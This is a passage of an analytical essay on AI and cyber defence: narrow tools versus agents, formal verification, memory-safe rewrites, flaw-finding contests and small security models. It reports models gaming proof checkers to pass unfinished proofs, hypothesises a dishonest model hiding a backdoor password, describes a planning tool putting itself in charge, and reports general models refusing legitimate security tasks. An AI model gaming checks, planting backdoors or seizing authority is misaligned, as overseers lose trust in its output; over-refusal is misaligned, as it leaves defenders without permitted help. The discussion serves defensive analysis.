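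Gwern's first argument is economic. When every step in a process but one gets faster, the slow step limits the overall speedup. If a person's approval takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. In Gwern's example, a person who accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading system limits it to twice its original speed.

The argument that narrower tools are enough is stronger for jobs that leave time for a person to review the work. Suppose a hospital takes 30 minutes to investigate an intrusion and another ten for a manager to approve disconnecting a server. Even if a machine could investigate instantly, approval would still take ten minutes, which is too long if the intruder can copy the patient records in five. But if a patch takes a week to write and test, an hour's review by a programmer adds little delay.

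Human approval may also be less useful than it seems. Gwern points to chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first the players improved on the program's choices. From around 2007, as the programs got better, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A security analyst who approves hundreds of recommendations a day could likewise end up responsible for all of them without being able to judge most of them.

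For the fast cases, Drexler separates tactical decisions, where speed may justify letting a machine act, from strategic ones, where quality matters more and people have time to choose among options. People can also approve a quick response in advance. The hospital's managers could decide beforehand that the system may cut off any office computer at once but must never interfere with a patient monitor. The system can then act in seconds while its authority stays narrow. Help Net Security's *Waiting for AI superintelligence?* reports academic research that makes a similar distinction, with machines matching people at tactical execution while people set the objectives and limits, but it does not name the research.

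Gwern's second argument is that agents are also more intelligent than tools. An agent can improve its answers by choosing which data to examine, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. He also gives a short proof that an agent with enough data should never do worse than a tool, because it can learn when to stop acting and behave like one.

The harness that Carlini and colleagues built for Mythos Preview supports him, since the model would probably have found less if it could only label one function at a time. But the model ran all of its tests inside a sealed-off copy of the software, so they show the value of letting a flaw-finder experiment without showing that it needs the authority to change a working server. A harness can also reduce the number of choices a simpler model has to make, by giving it each function in turn and running every exploit it suggests.

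Keeping a system within that authority is a separate problem. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical planning tool that is asked for the best way to reach a goal with the resources at hand. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers wanted one. Aguirre agrees that pushing hard to increase one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and Drexler accepts that separate services, once joined, might begin to act like an agent that nobody designed.

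These arguments are strongest against systems that are very capable and narrow only in authority, because only their permissions restrain them. They have little force against a fuzzer, which doesn't plan. Gwern's economic argument is mainly a prediction about what people will choose under competition, and hospitals might well come to prefer agents without needing them. He also allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

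### How much a defender has to know

A different reply is that defence takes broad knowledge, because the evidence of an attack is spread across code, networks and people. Suppose a doctor's account copies 40,000 patient records at three in the morning. A model trained only on network traffic can flag this as unusual. Telling whether it is theft requires knowing that the hospital is moving to a new records system this week, and that the doctor is helping with the move and working the night shift. Code can pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In the FFmpeg flaw described earlier, the danger came from the interaction between the table and the slice counter, each of which made sense alone.

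Aguirre gives the example of driving, which looks like a narrow task. Fairly small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but he writes that reaching the reliability safety demands takes extensive knowledge of the real world. If intrusion detection is similar, narrow systems might handle ordinary alerts but fail on the strange ones that a skilled intruder is likely to cause. The analogy is plausible, but testing it would require comparing narrow and more general systems on real intrusions.

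The need for context is a serious problem for systems with narrow training, but less so for systems with a narrow task, which can still draw on wide knowledge, as in Drexler's translation example. Such a system still needs the right information, but a person could often collect and supply it. For example, the hospital already employs the analyst who phones the doctor at three in the morning, and she uses general intelligence when she does so.

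A system can have wide context without the authority to change anything. But an attacker who took over an assistant that could read everything would have found the hospital's code, logs and email in one place. NIST's advice to give each employee only the access the job requires applies to software too, so defenders have to give up some context for safety even when the system itself is harmless.

### A flaw-finder can serve either side

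Critics also object that a tool that finds flaws for defenders will find them for attackers too. Gwern notes that people can misuse even a perfectly contained tool, and Drexler notes that AI services could empower bad actors. Aguirre would regulate an expert virology system more strictly than its general ability alone would require, even if the system were narrow and passive.

None of the three kinds of narrowness removes this problem. An attacker with his own copy of a flaw-finder sets its task and authority himself, and narrow training does not help because security is the subject he wants it to know. In the earlier table of invented figures, defenders end up worse off if both sides get a flaw-finder and repair stays slow, and this applies to a specialised flaw-finder as much as to a general one.

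Buterin favours tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. Programs that install patches or check that backups work fit that description well, because they are of little use to an intruder. A program that detects intrusions mostly helps defenders, though an attacker with a copy can practise against it until he can evade it. Even a tool that writes patches has some value to attackers, since a patch can reveal the flaw it repairs. Tools that find flaws or write exploits are the hardest to limit to defensive use, and most of the present dispute is about them.

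But the objection does not show that defenders need general AI. Attackers can use a frontier model to find the same flaws, and it can also help them with the rest of the operation, from writing the deceptive email to sorting through the stolen files. The risk of misuse is a reason to control access to all flaw-finding tools, whether narrow or general. Aguirre accepts such controls for his own tools and wants strong limits on which powerful systems developers may publish.

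### What would count as evidence

The proposals give reasons why people might prefer narrower systems, but experiments are needed to show whether those systems are enough. The experiments have to cover each job, because success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

| Job | What an equal result would be | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Catching as many of the flaws that attackers would find | Programmers' time spent on false reports |
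| Triage | Putting the same urgent flaws first | A dangerous flaw left at the bottom of the pile |
| Patching | Repairs that stop the exploit and break nothing else | A fault in software that used to work |
| Detecting intruders | Noticing the same intrusions as early | Analysts who stop reading alerts |
| Responding | Containing the intruder with as little disruption | A ward that loses its records |

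If attackers are using a frontier model to find flaws, the number of those same flaws that a defender's specialised tool finds matters more than the tool's total. The tool and the model might each find 50 flaws but have only ten in common, in which case the tool would miss 40 of the flaws that the model finds.

A tool that is cheaper to run can cost more overall if it produces more false positives. Suppose a general model and a specialised tool both catch all ten flaws in the 10,000 pieces of the X-ray program, but the general model has a false-positive rate of 1% and the specialised tool 5%. The maker then has to read about 110 reports from the general model or about 510 from the specialised tool. At half an hour per report and $100 an hour, reading them costs about $5,500 or $25,500. The general model would be cheaper overall even if it cost $15,000 more to run.

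A tool that finds fewer flaws could still be the better defence if it helps the defender fix more of them in time. In the earlier case, the defender found 60% of the attacker's flaws and fixed half of those in time, which left 140 usable flaws. A specialised tool that found only 50%, but whose clear reports let the defender fix 70% of those in time, would leave 130. These numbers are invented too.

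A fair test would also keep the general system out of every stage. If a frontier model has already found a flaw, and the testers give a small model only the file that contains it, the small model has skipped most of the search. The test also relies on a larger model if a harness sends every report to a frontier model for checking, or if the small model learned from a larger one's output. In that last case, defenders could run the small model alone, but somebody would have had to build the large one first. The cleanest comparison would use software whose flaws are still unknown and give each side the same budget, including the hours people spend checking the results.

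Drexler and Aguirre both propose combinations of tools, so a frontier model should also be compared with a set of tools run by competent people. If one small model fails alone, that shows only that this model was not enough. Defenders also don't need the tools to equal the frontier model. The tools might find fewer flaws and still be sufficient, if the hospital's other defences stop attackers who exploit the flaws the tools missed.

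## Proof, safer languages and other defences that remove flaws

A defender who relies on finding flaws has to keep up with everyone else looking for them. Programmers can partly avoid this competition by writing software in which whole classes of flaw cannot occur, which lowers F, the number of flaws in the earlier formula. The attacker's intelligence then matters less, because there are fewer flaws to exploit. The two main methods, formal verification and memory-safe languages, are much older than AI that finds flaws at expert level.

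### Proving a small program correct

Formal verification starts with a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. Take the part of the X-ray program that copies an image into the memory reserved for it, called the buffer. Its specification could have two clauses:

1. The program never writes outside the buffer.
2. If the image fits, the program copies all of it. Otherwise it rejects the image.

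The program itself is short. Numbering starts at 0, so a buffer of 100 bytes ends at position 99.

```
if length(image) > length(buffer): reject and stop
i = 0
while i < length(image):
    buffer[i] = image[i]
    i = i + 1
accept
```

A *proof* covers every possible image, while a tester would try only some. It shows that whenever the program reaches the "while" line, i is no larger than the image's length and the buffer holds the image's first i bytes. Both facts are true at the start, when i is 0. The loop continues only while i is smaller than the image's length, and the opening line has ruled out images longer than the buffer, so each write lands inside the buffer. Each pass copies one byte and adds 1 to i, so both facts are true again when the program returns to the "while" line. Since i grows on every pass, the loop must end, and by then the buffer holds the whole image. If a programmer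 deletes the opening line, the proof fails because nothing guarantees that i stays within the buffer.

A *checker* then uses fixed rules to confirm that each step of the proof follows, given the specification and the program. Finding the right statement about the loop can take insight, but checking it is mechanical. Users therefore have to trust the checker and the specification, but not whoever wrote the proof. Lean, a language for writing proofs, relies on a small core of code to check them. Dafny and Verus, two systems for verifying programs, hand most steps to an automatic solver, which saves labour but is a much larger piece of software to trust.

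### A verified kernel and a helicopter

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may use. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the group verified 7,500 of seL4's 8,700 lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long. The project took about 25 person-years, including time spent developing new tools, and the kernel's proof accounted for roughly 12 of them. At 12 person-years per 7,500 lines, verifying half a million lines would take about 800 person-years.

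The proof in the original paper, *seL4*, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware are correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe further proofs, including one that the compiled program behaves as the C code specifies, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The developers' own count, in seL4's *Fact Sheet*, is 1.3 million lines of proof and no violation of a verified property since 2009. For outside evidence, the seL4 project points to CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. Researchers tested it with random programs for six CPU-years, and as of 2011 it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrongly translated code.

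In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, the US defence research agency DARPA had professional attackers test verified software. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the attackers first took over the flight-control computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Researchers then rebuilt its software with formal methods and divided it into partitions, kept apart by a verified kernel. The attackers had six weeks to break in again and failed. DARPA then gave them control of the partition that ran the camera, and they could not get out of it, even in a later test with two pilots on board. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) adds that the in-flight attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

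The test was demanding because the attackers could read the design documents and source code. They also reported flaws during the programme, and the researchers fixed them, so the result reflects ordinary testing as well as proof. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher concludes only that formal methods can make systems "significantly more secure than current norms".

Six weeks of human effort cannot show what a frontier model would find, but a proof holds against an attacker of any ability as long as its assumptions are true. A more capable attacker would have to look for something the proof leaves out, such as a fault in the hardware or a mistake in the specification.

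### Languages that rule out memory errors

Writing a program in a memory-safe language guarantees less than a full proof but takes far less work. C lets a program write past the end of a buffer, as in the X-ray example. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the program stores the buffer's length and checks each position against it before writing. If the X-ray program's author forgets to check the image's size, the program halts at the first byte that does not fit. An attacker can still crash the hospital's server, but cannot use this mistake to run instructions on it. Rust's compiler also rejects most code that uses a piece of memory after releasing it, another common source of exploits.

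Google has moved new Android code towards memory-safe languages since about 2019 and has published the results.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | about 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | below 20% | not given |

The latest figure comes from Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*. The number of memory errors fell along with their share, so the share did not fall just because other flaws became more common. Memory errors are also the flaws most worth removing. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that they made up about a third of that year's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones. Google cautions that the correlation between using safer languages and having fewer memory errors does not prove cause, and it had added other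 protections during the same years. However, it says other projects with those protections saw no such shift.

Android achieved this while leaving most of its old code in place. Google (2024) explains that flaws in code become rarer over time as people find and fix them. If the average flaw lasts λ years, the share left after t years is e^(−t/λ). With Google's figure of 2.5 years for λ, new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. So most of the benefit comes from writing new code safely.

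This curve counts only flaws that someone eventually found, so it depends on who is searching. If models can find many more flaws like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, old C code is less safe than the curve suggests, and there is less reason to leave it alone.

Rust has an "unsafe" mode for jobs such as talking to hardware, in which the compiler relaxes some of its checks. About 4% of Android's Rust code uses it. Vander Stoep describes a buffer overflow in such code. Google caught it before release, and a protective feature of Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway. It was the only potential memory vulnerability found in about five million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because people have had longer to search the older code, but it is too large for that to be the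 main explanation.

Other kinds of flaw remain. Android's November 2026 updates patched over 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026), whereas Google's bulletins listed about 20 a month in 2022. The two counts may not cover the same components, and the newer one doesn't give the share that were memory errors, so it doesn't show whether the decline continued in 2026.

### Limiting what an intruder can gain

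Some defences work even after an attacker has found a flaw. The helicopter's partitions are an example of *isolation*. A hospital can do the same by running the program that opens X-ray images on a machine with no route to the billing system or the patient database. An attacker who takes over the program then has access to only one image queue.

Encryption protects data from anyone who lacks the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion a second would need more than ten billion billion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that the standard ciphers have no shortcut, but decades of public attempts have found no practical one. A very capable attacker would do better to steal the key. Encryption therefore protects a stolen backup well but does little for a running server that decrypts records all day.

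Holding less data is the simplest way to limit what an attacker can take. An attacker can't take a record from the hospital once the hospital has deleted it, though the law may require the hospital to keep many records for years.

A phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey, protects against deception. The doctor's phone holds a secret key that never leaves it. At login, the phone uses the key to sign a fresh random number together with the address of the site asking for the signature. A perfect copy of the hospital's login page may fool the doctor, but the signature will carry the fake site's address and the real site will reject it, however persuasive the phishing email was. An attacker could still take over the doctor's computer after login, or talk the help desk into registering a new phone.

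A defender can use any of these measures without being as clever as the attacker, but someone has to set them up properly on every system that matters and keep them that way.

### Where the guarantees stop

A proof covers only what its specification covers. If the X-ray specification had only its first clause, a program that rejected every image would satisfy it. Even with both clauses, a verified program could show the images to anyone if nobody specified who may view them. Writing down everything a hospital's records system should and shouldn't do would be very hard, because much of it depends on judgement and local rules.

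Old code is the larger practical obstacle. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* reports that the modem in Google's Pixel phones runs tens of megabytes of compiled C and C++. In April 2026, Google announced a Rust replacement for the code that reads messages translating internet names into addresses. This code is a sensible place to start because it handles data from strangers. Most of the modem's code is still in C and C++.

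Proofs and safer languages mostly cannot prevent people's mistakes or wrong settings. Proving the X-ray program correct would not have fixed the faulty email setting on Brockman's website.

### General models that write proofs and translate code

The main objection to proof and safer languages has always been their cost, which general models are now reducing. This complicates the case against relying on such models, because the best alternatives to using AI to find flaws may also depend on AI.

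In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well general-purpose models write verified programs. They collected 12,504 specifications, kept 10,868 after quality checks, and asked models to supply both code and proof. When the checker rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Most tasks asked for a single function, which is much smaller than an operating system kernel.

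Bursuc and colleagues report that success on an easier task, completing the proofs of existing Dafny programs, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Models do much worse when they aren't given the specification. *VeriContest* (2026) set ten models 1,006 problems from programming contests, and every model scored below 7% when it had to write the specification, code and proof together. No benchmark for Lean or Verus has become standard, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes, so progress in either is hard to track from one study to the next.

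The harness also matters a great deal here. *WybeCoder* (2026) raised the score on one set of Lean tasks from 15% to 55% at small budgets by combining automatic solvers with proofs written by the model. *AxDafny* (2026) compares systems that complete Dafny proofs. DafnyPro reached 86.2%, but only 76.2% without its added proof hints, and dafny-annotator reached 50.6% in 2024 with a small open-weight model. Small models can therefore do much of the routine work, though these scores do not isolate the effect of model size. All these tests came before GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what the best models can do now.

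Translation may help sooner, because it needs no specification beyond the old program's behaviour. DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme aims to automate the conversion of old C code by combining language models with conventional program analysis. DARPA wants the resulting Rust to be as good as a skilled programmer would write. This matters because a literal translation can leave much of the code in unsafe blocks, which keep some of the old risks.

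A striking example is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines from Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, to Rust in 11 days. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic frontier model, with up to 64 copies running at once. One copy translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the resulting changes. The work cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year, and says the team would never have spent that time on it.

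Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks on some systems, all passed before he merged the new code. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, but it also fixed 128 bugs in the old version. One of the 19 was a mistake carried over from the Zig code that would have written just past the end of a list, but Rust stopped the program before it could overwrite memory. However, about 4% of the new code is in unsafe blocks, and the reviewing copies caught at least one dangerous memory error that the compiler had accepted.

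Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is not independent. Willison (2026) confirmed that his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained the unreleased version of Bun. This supports the claim that the new code is in daily use, but it is little evidence that the code is secure. Fewer crashes and memory leaks are good signs, but it will take time and hostile testing to find out how many exploitable flaws are left.

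### Whether a checker makes an untrusted model safe to use

Max Tegmark, who also worked on the vericoding benchmark, and Steve Omohundro propose in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people accept the work of powerful AI only when it comes with a proof that it meets human specifications. A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check, so people would not have to understand or trust the system that found it. The hospital could safely use an image copier written by a model that would steal patient records if it could, provided that the checker passed the proof and the hospital ran only the code the proof covered.

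This works for the image copier because its specification is complete and short. In a larger program, a dishonest model could more easily add something harmful, such as a hidden password in a part that the specification never mentions. This would be easier still if the model also wrote the specification. Models can also try to trick the checker. In the vericoding tests they sometimes did, for example with commands that make it accept an unfinished proof. Bursuc and colleagues screened for the tricks they knew about, but a more capable model might find others. Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a result, which exposes the most obvious trick.

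Bun had much weaker protection against a dishonest model. The compiler limits memory errors in the safe parts of the code, no matter who wrote that code, and the tests check the cases that the people who wrote them thought of. Neither would reliably detect a hidden password. Sumner read much of the code, but nobody can read a million new lines closely in 11 days, so the project also relied on the model's honesty.

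A checker also controls only what the model delivers. While the model is working, it may have access to a network, files and tools, which it can use to do harm before anyone examines the finished code. The safest arrangement would be to run the model in isolation and release only the program and its proof.

### Using a powerful model once

A model that watches a hospital's network has to run every day, and the hospital loses that protection if the developer withdraws the model, but a program that a model has translated into a safer language can run without it. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had made Fable unavailable when he met Sumner to discuss the rewrite. The new version of Bun did not need Fable to run, and Rust's compiler would have gone on checking every change. Everyone who runs Bun can benefit from the translation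 without access to the model.

Software keeps changing, however, so the work is never quite finished. The seL4 developers accept a code change only once the proof passes again, so someone has to keep repairing the proof. Bun's team still uses Claude to write fixes for faults that its fuzzers find, and people review the fixes. Much of this later work is smaller than the original project, and people or weaker models could do some of it.

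One-off use therefore weakens the case for giving every defender permanent access to a frontier model, because a few supervised teams could translate or verify the most important shared software for everyone. Building the model would still carry risk, and nobody has shown that a smaller one could have translated Bun as well. But Mythos-class models already exist, so such a programme could start without more capable successors.

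Android also began moving to safer languages without a frontier model. Its yearly memory errors had fallen from 223 to 85 by 2022, before general models could do much of a programmer's work. It is unclear whether people can replace the world's old C code fast enough at that pace, since attackers may soon be able to search it for flaws with models like Mythos Preview.

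## Contests and benchmarks of automatic flaw-finders

Most old code will not be proved correct or rewritten in safer languages for years, so someone still has to search it for flaws. Contests and benchmarks compare automatic systems for doing this. The organisers plant flaws in a program, or take an old version whose flaws have since become public, and count how many each system finds. Two measures recur in the results. *Recall* is the share of the real flaws that a system finds, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are real. A low false-positive rate does not guarantee high precision. The X-ray program had a false-positive rate of 1%, but only about one in eleven of its reports was real.

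Many people who run these tests work for companies that sell security tools. Some tests also measure skill at attack, so a hospital can learn more from them about its attackers than about what it should buy.

### The older methods

In modern *fuzzing*, a tool starts from a few valid files, changes some bytes, runs the program on the result and records which parts of the code ran. If a changed file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. It can work deep into a program this way without understanding it, and each crash comes with the input that caused it. But a fuzzer only detects what looks like a failure. If the X-ray program sent a patient's images to anyone who asked, it would not crash, so a fuzzer could miss the flaw. According to *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an attack that makes a program fetch the wrong file can also look like normal operation unless someone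 has specified what the tool should watch for.

*Symbolic execution* treats the input as a set of unknowns, as in algebra. Suppose the X-ray program accepts only files that begin with a particular four-byte code, and its buffer holds 100 bytes. A random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching the code. A symbolic executor instead derives two conditions for making the program write outside the buffer: the first four bytes must equal the code, and the length must exceed 100. A solver then computes a file that meets both. This is difficult for real programs because each yes-or-no decision can double the number of routes through the program, so 30 decisions in a row can produce about a billion routes.

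*Static analysis* examines code without running it. A rule might require a program to check any length it reads from a file before using it in a copy instruction, and the tool then traces every such length. CodeQL and Semgrep are common static analysis tools. They can scan large programs with little computation, but people have to write the rules and sort out the ambiguous warnings. Static analysis also overlaps with symbolic execution, which *Static Security Vulnerability Scanning of Proprietary and Open-Source Software* (2025) lists among the techniques that static analysers use. In a small comparison in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free edition of Semgrep found none of the known flaws in four WordPress plugins. A method based on language models found three of the four, though better rules for Semgrep might have narrowed the gap.

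### A contest without language models

DARPA, a government agency, held the first large contest between automatic flaw-finders, the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA (2016) describes its final, on 4 August 2016, as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won. The systems had to find, exploit and patch flaws without human help, so the contest measured both attack and defence. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the machines relied on techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, and worked on simplified programs for an artificial kind of computer.

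Machines could carry out the whole cycle, from finding flaws to fixing them, before capable language models existed. That is evidence against the idea that only general AI can automate this work, but the machines worked on simplified programs, unlike the software hospitals use.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the idea in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, organised with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. Teams worked on real open-source software in C and Java and could use language models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI collaborated on the contest, and so had an interest in its success. It measured defence, awarding up to six points for a patch and up to two for an input that triggered a flaw. Teams lost points for inaccurate submissions.

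DARPA (2024) reported that the systems in the semifinal found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real flaw in the database program SQLite3. Seven of the 42 teams went on to the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) names Team Atlanta the winner.

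ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the finalists together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Sources give different totals for the planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 70, which means the finalists found 77%, while *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), gives 63, which means they found 86%. Zhang and Park's group includes members of the winning team and people who ran the contest, and it worked from the contest's database. ARPA-H first reported 18 real flaws, with 11 patches, but Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

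The organisers put the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's slides show that a task means a successful submission, whether a triggering input, a patch, a judgement on a static analyser's warning or a bundle of these. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct planted flaws, patches included. This figure is much higher than $152 partly because several teams often found the same flaw. A hospital's software supplier would need to run only one system, so its cost per flaw might fall between the two figures.

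### What the language models added

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs to see what the older tools could have found alone, giving them 16 processor cores for up to six hours at a time. Over three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Together, the teams found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzers missed.

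Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this improvement, because most teams had added them to ordinary fuzzing. Some flaws lay behind code that accepted only a properly built spreadsheet or correctly compressed data. A language model can read that code, work out what it accepts, and write a small program that produces a suitable file. In 15 of the 22 cases the system also had information about which parts of the code had recently changed, which suggested where to look. Two teams used an older technique for steering fuzzers towards changed code, but in these tasks it found no flaws that other teams had missed.

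This is an estimate, since nobody ran a team's system again without the language models, and longer fuzzing might have found more. The models failed on two flaws that required several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, where a mistake at one step spoiled the rest. Conventional software does such calculations perfectly, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could help check the models' work.

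The final ranking is weak evidence about which models were best. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to how reliably their systems kept running. One program, Wireshark, took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which may have brought down two of the systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent could have finished in the top three. In their tests, the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from early 2025 that is much weaker than current ones. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed mid-tier models are enough when engineers divide the problem well.

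These results suggest that defenders could automate a good deal of flaw-finding and repair without a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which did not yet exist. But most of the planted flaws imitated old ones, and the planted flaws were not chosen to be exceptionally difficult. The contest also provided little evidence about specialised models, because only one team ended up using an open-weight model that it had trained further. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

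Patching was harder than the scores indicate. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents the flaws and inputs that triggered them. Experts then read every patch that passed the automatic checks, and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the simpler agent. Even the most accurate of the high-scoring teams got roughly a fifth of its patches wrong. One rejected patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of the picture the wrong colours. A hospital could not accept that error in an X-ray program, and automatic tests might not detect it.

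### Small models trained for security

The contest compared whole systems, but other researchers have compared models directly to see whether a small model trained for security can match a large general one.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good desktop computer, to decide whether code is flawed and, if so, what kind of flaw it has. They report that the model outperformed many larger open-weight and commercial models on a test of defence using code in C, C++, Python and Java. They then built a harness that uses CodeQL to collect related code for the model to read. In five real projects, this system found more flaws than CodeQL alone or the fuzzer AFL++, and it also found 15 zero-days in current software. The researchers work at American universities and do not present the model as a commercial product, but they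 evaluated it themselves.

This is good evidence that a small model can find flaws that older tools miss. But the comparison with large models is out of date, because the leading commercial models that Nie and colleagues mention include o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations behind the models attackers may soon have.

*Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) used even smaller models, with 350 million, one billion and three billion parameters. Most of the researchers work for Cisco, which sells security products. Their benchmark also measures defence. In each of its 500 tasks, drawn from 290 real projects, the model is given a general type of flaw, searches a whole project using read-only commands, and must name the files that contain the flaw.

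The largest Antares model scored 0.223, close to GPT-5.5 and ahead of much larger open-weight models. The score is F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model with precision and recall both at about 22% would get this score. It would miss nearly four in five of the flawed files, and nearly four in five of the files it named would be sound. The small model came close to a large general one, but both mostly failed at the task. Its low cost is more impressive. It ran all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, at less than $0.002 each, and Vijay and colleagues say that frontier models would cost over $100 for the same set. They also say that an organisation can run the model internally, so its source code never has to leave. A company that wants to scan its code after every change may find such a tool worth having even if it misses a lot.

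### A company's case for specialised models

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) argue most strongly for building foundation models specifically for security. Their company, SuperIntel, makes such models. They trained one version of an 80-billion-parameter open-weight model for defence and another for attack.

In a test of defence, each model judged 150 pieces of code, of which 78 were flawed and 72 sound. SuperIntel's defence model wrongly flagged seven of the sound pieces as flawed, a false-positive rate of 9.7%. Codex 5.3, an OpenAI model for programming, wrongly flagged 11, and the other general models between 20 and 33. The general models' rates ran from 15% to 46%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 10–50%. SuperIntel's model found 66 of the 78 flawed pieces, compared with 64 for Codex 5.3 and 72 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

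The specialised model was the most accurate overall, but it beat Codex 5.3 by only a handful of cases. Even its false-positive rate of 9.7% would be unworkable without a second check, since it would produce about 970 false reports on the X-ray program's 9,990 sound pieces of code. The real figure could be lower, because ordinary code may be easier to judge than the test examples.

The second test measures skill at the kind of authorised attack that companies pay for to find their own weaknesses. Dahiya and colleagues built five web applications with 118 known flaws and let the models probe them without seeing the code. The table gives totals across the five applications, all from runs with Claude Code, which uses Anthropic's general models.

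| How the model worked | Flaws found, of 118 |
|---|---|
| A direct request to find flaws | 17 (14%) |
| The same, with professional security tools | 36 (31%) |
| With step-by-step procedures for each type of flaw | 83 (70%) |
| With similar procedures, and fixed rules to confirm each flaw | 68 (58%) |

According to the abstract, frontier models covered only 4–8% of the known flaws, or 10–19% with tools, but the paper's detailed results give higher figures. The largest improvement came from giving a general model a better harness, so the test is much stronger evidence for careful engineering than for specialised training. Dahiya and colleagues report that their attack model found about as many flaws as the general model in the same harness. Its main advantage was that it did not refuse tasks, whereas GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security tasks in two or three of every five runs.

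The researchers also tried to test Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, but their requests were repeatedly blocked as a possible cyber risk. The results therefore do not show how specialised models compare with the strongest general ones. The blocked requests show that restrictions can make a capable general model less useful to legitimate defenders.

### Small models that learn from larger ones

Small models that perform well may get their skill from larger ones. VulnLLM-R is the clearest case, because it learned by *distillation*, in which a small model trains on a larger model's output. Nie and colleagues took code already known to be flawed or sound and had two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reason about each piece and give a verdict. They discarded the reasoning that led to wrong verdicts, and wrote extra guidance for types of flaw that the larger models often misjudged.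 They then trained the small model to reproduce the remaining reasoning. They explain that the small model they started with had too little knowledge of security.

If every good small model needs a larger teacher model, small models would have been worse if no one had built large ones. This is a serious objection to the claim that defenders never needed large general models.

The objection is weaker against stopping now. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are already public, and neither is a frontier model today. Defenders can keep training small models on their output, or on the output of newer open-weight models, even if nobody builds a more capable successor to Mythos Preview. Part of the small models' skill also comes from human work. Nie and colleagues could discard wrong reasoning because they knew which code was flawed, and people had established much of that by ordinary means.

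The Antares models learned in another way. They first trained on examples of security reasoning and code search, then practised on projects with known flaws, earning a reward for naming the right files. A program can calculate that reward from a list of the flawed files, so this stage needs no larger model as a judge. The Antares models started from small general language models made by IBM, so although they are specialised, some of their training was general.

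Keeping small models up to date is harder, because both methods depend on flaws that someone has already found. If a new frontier model discovers a kind of flaw that no available teacher can explain, as Mythos Preview might have done with the FFmpeg flaw, small models could miss it until people or a stronger model supplied examples. How long defenders can tolerate that delay depends on how soon attackers get the stronger model.

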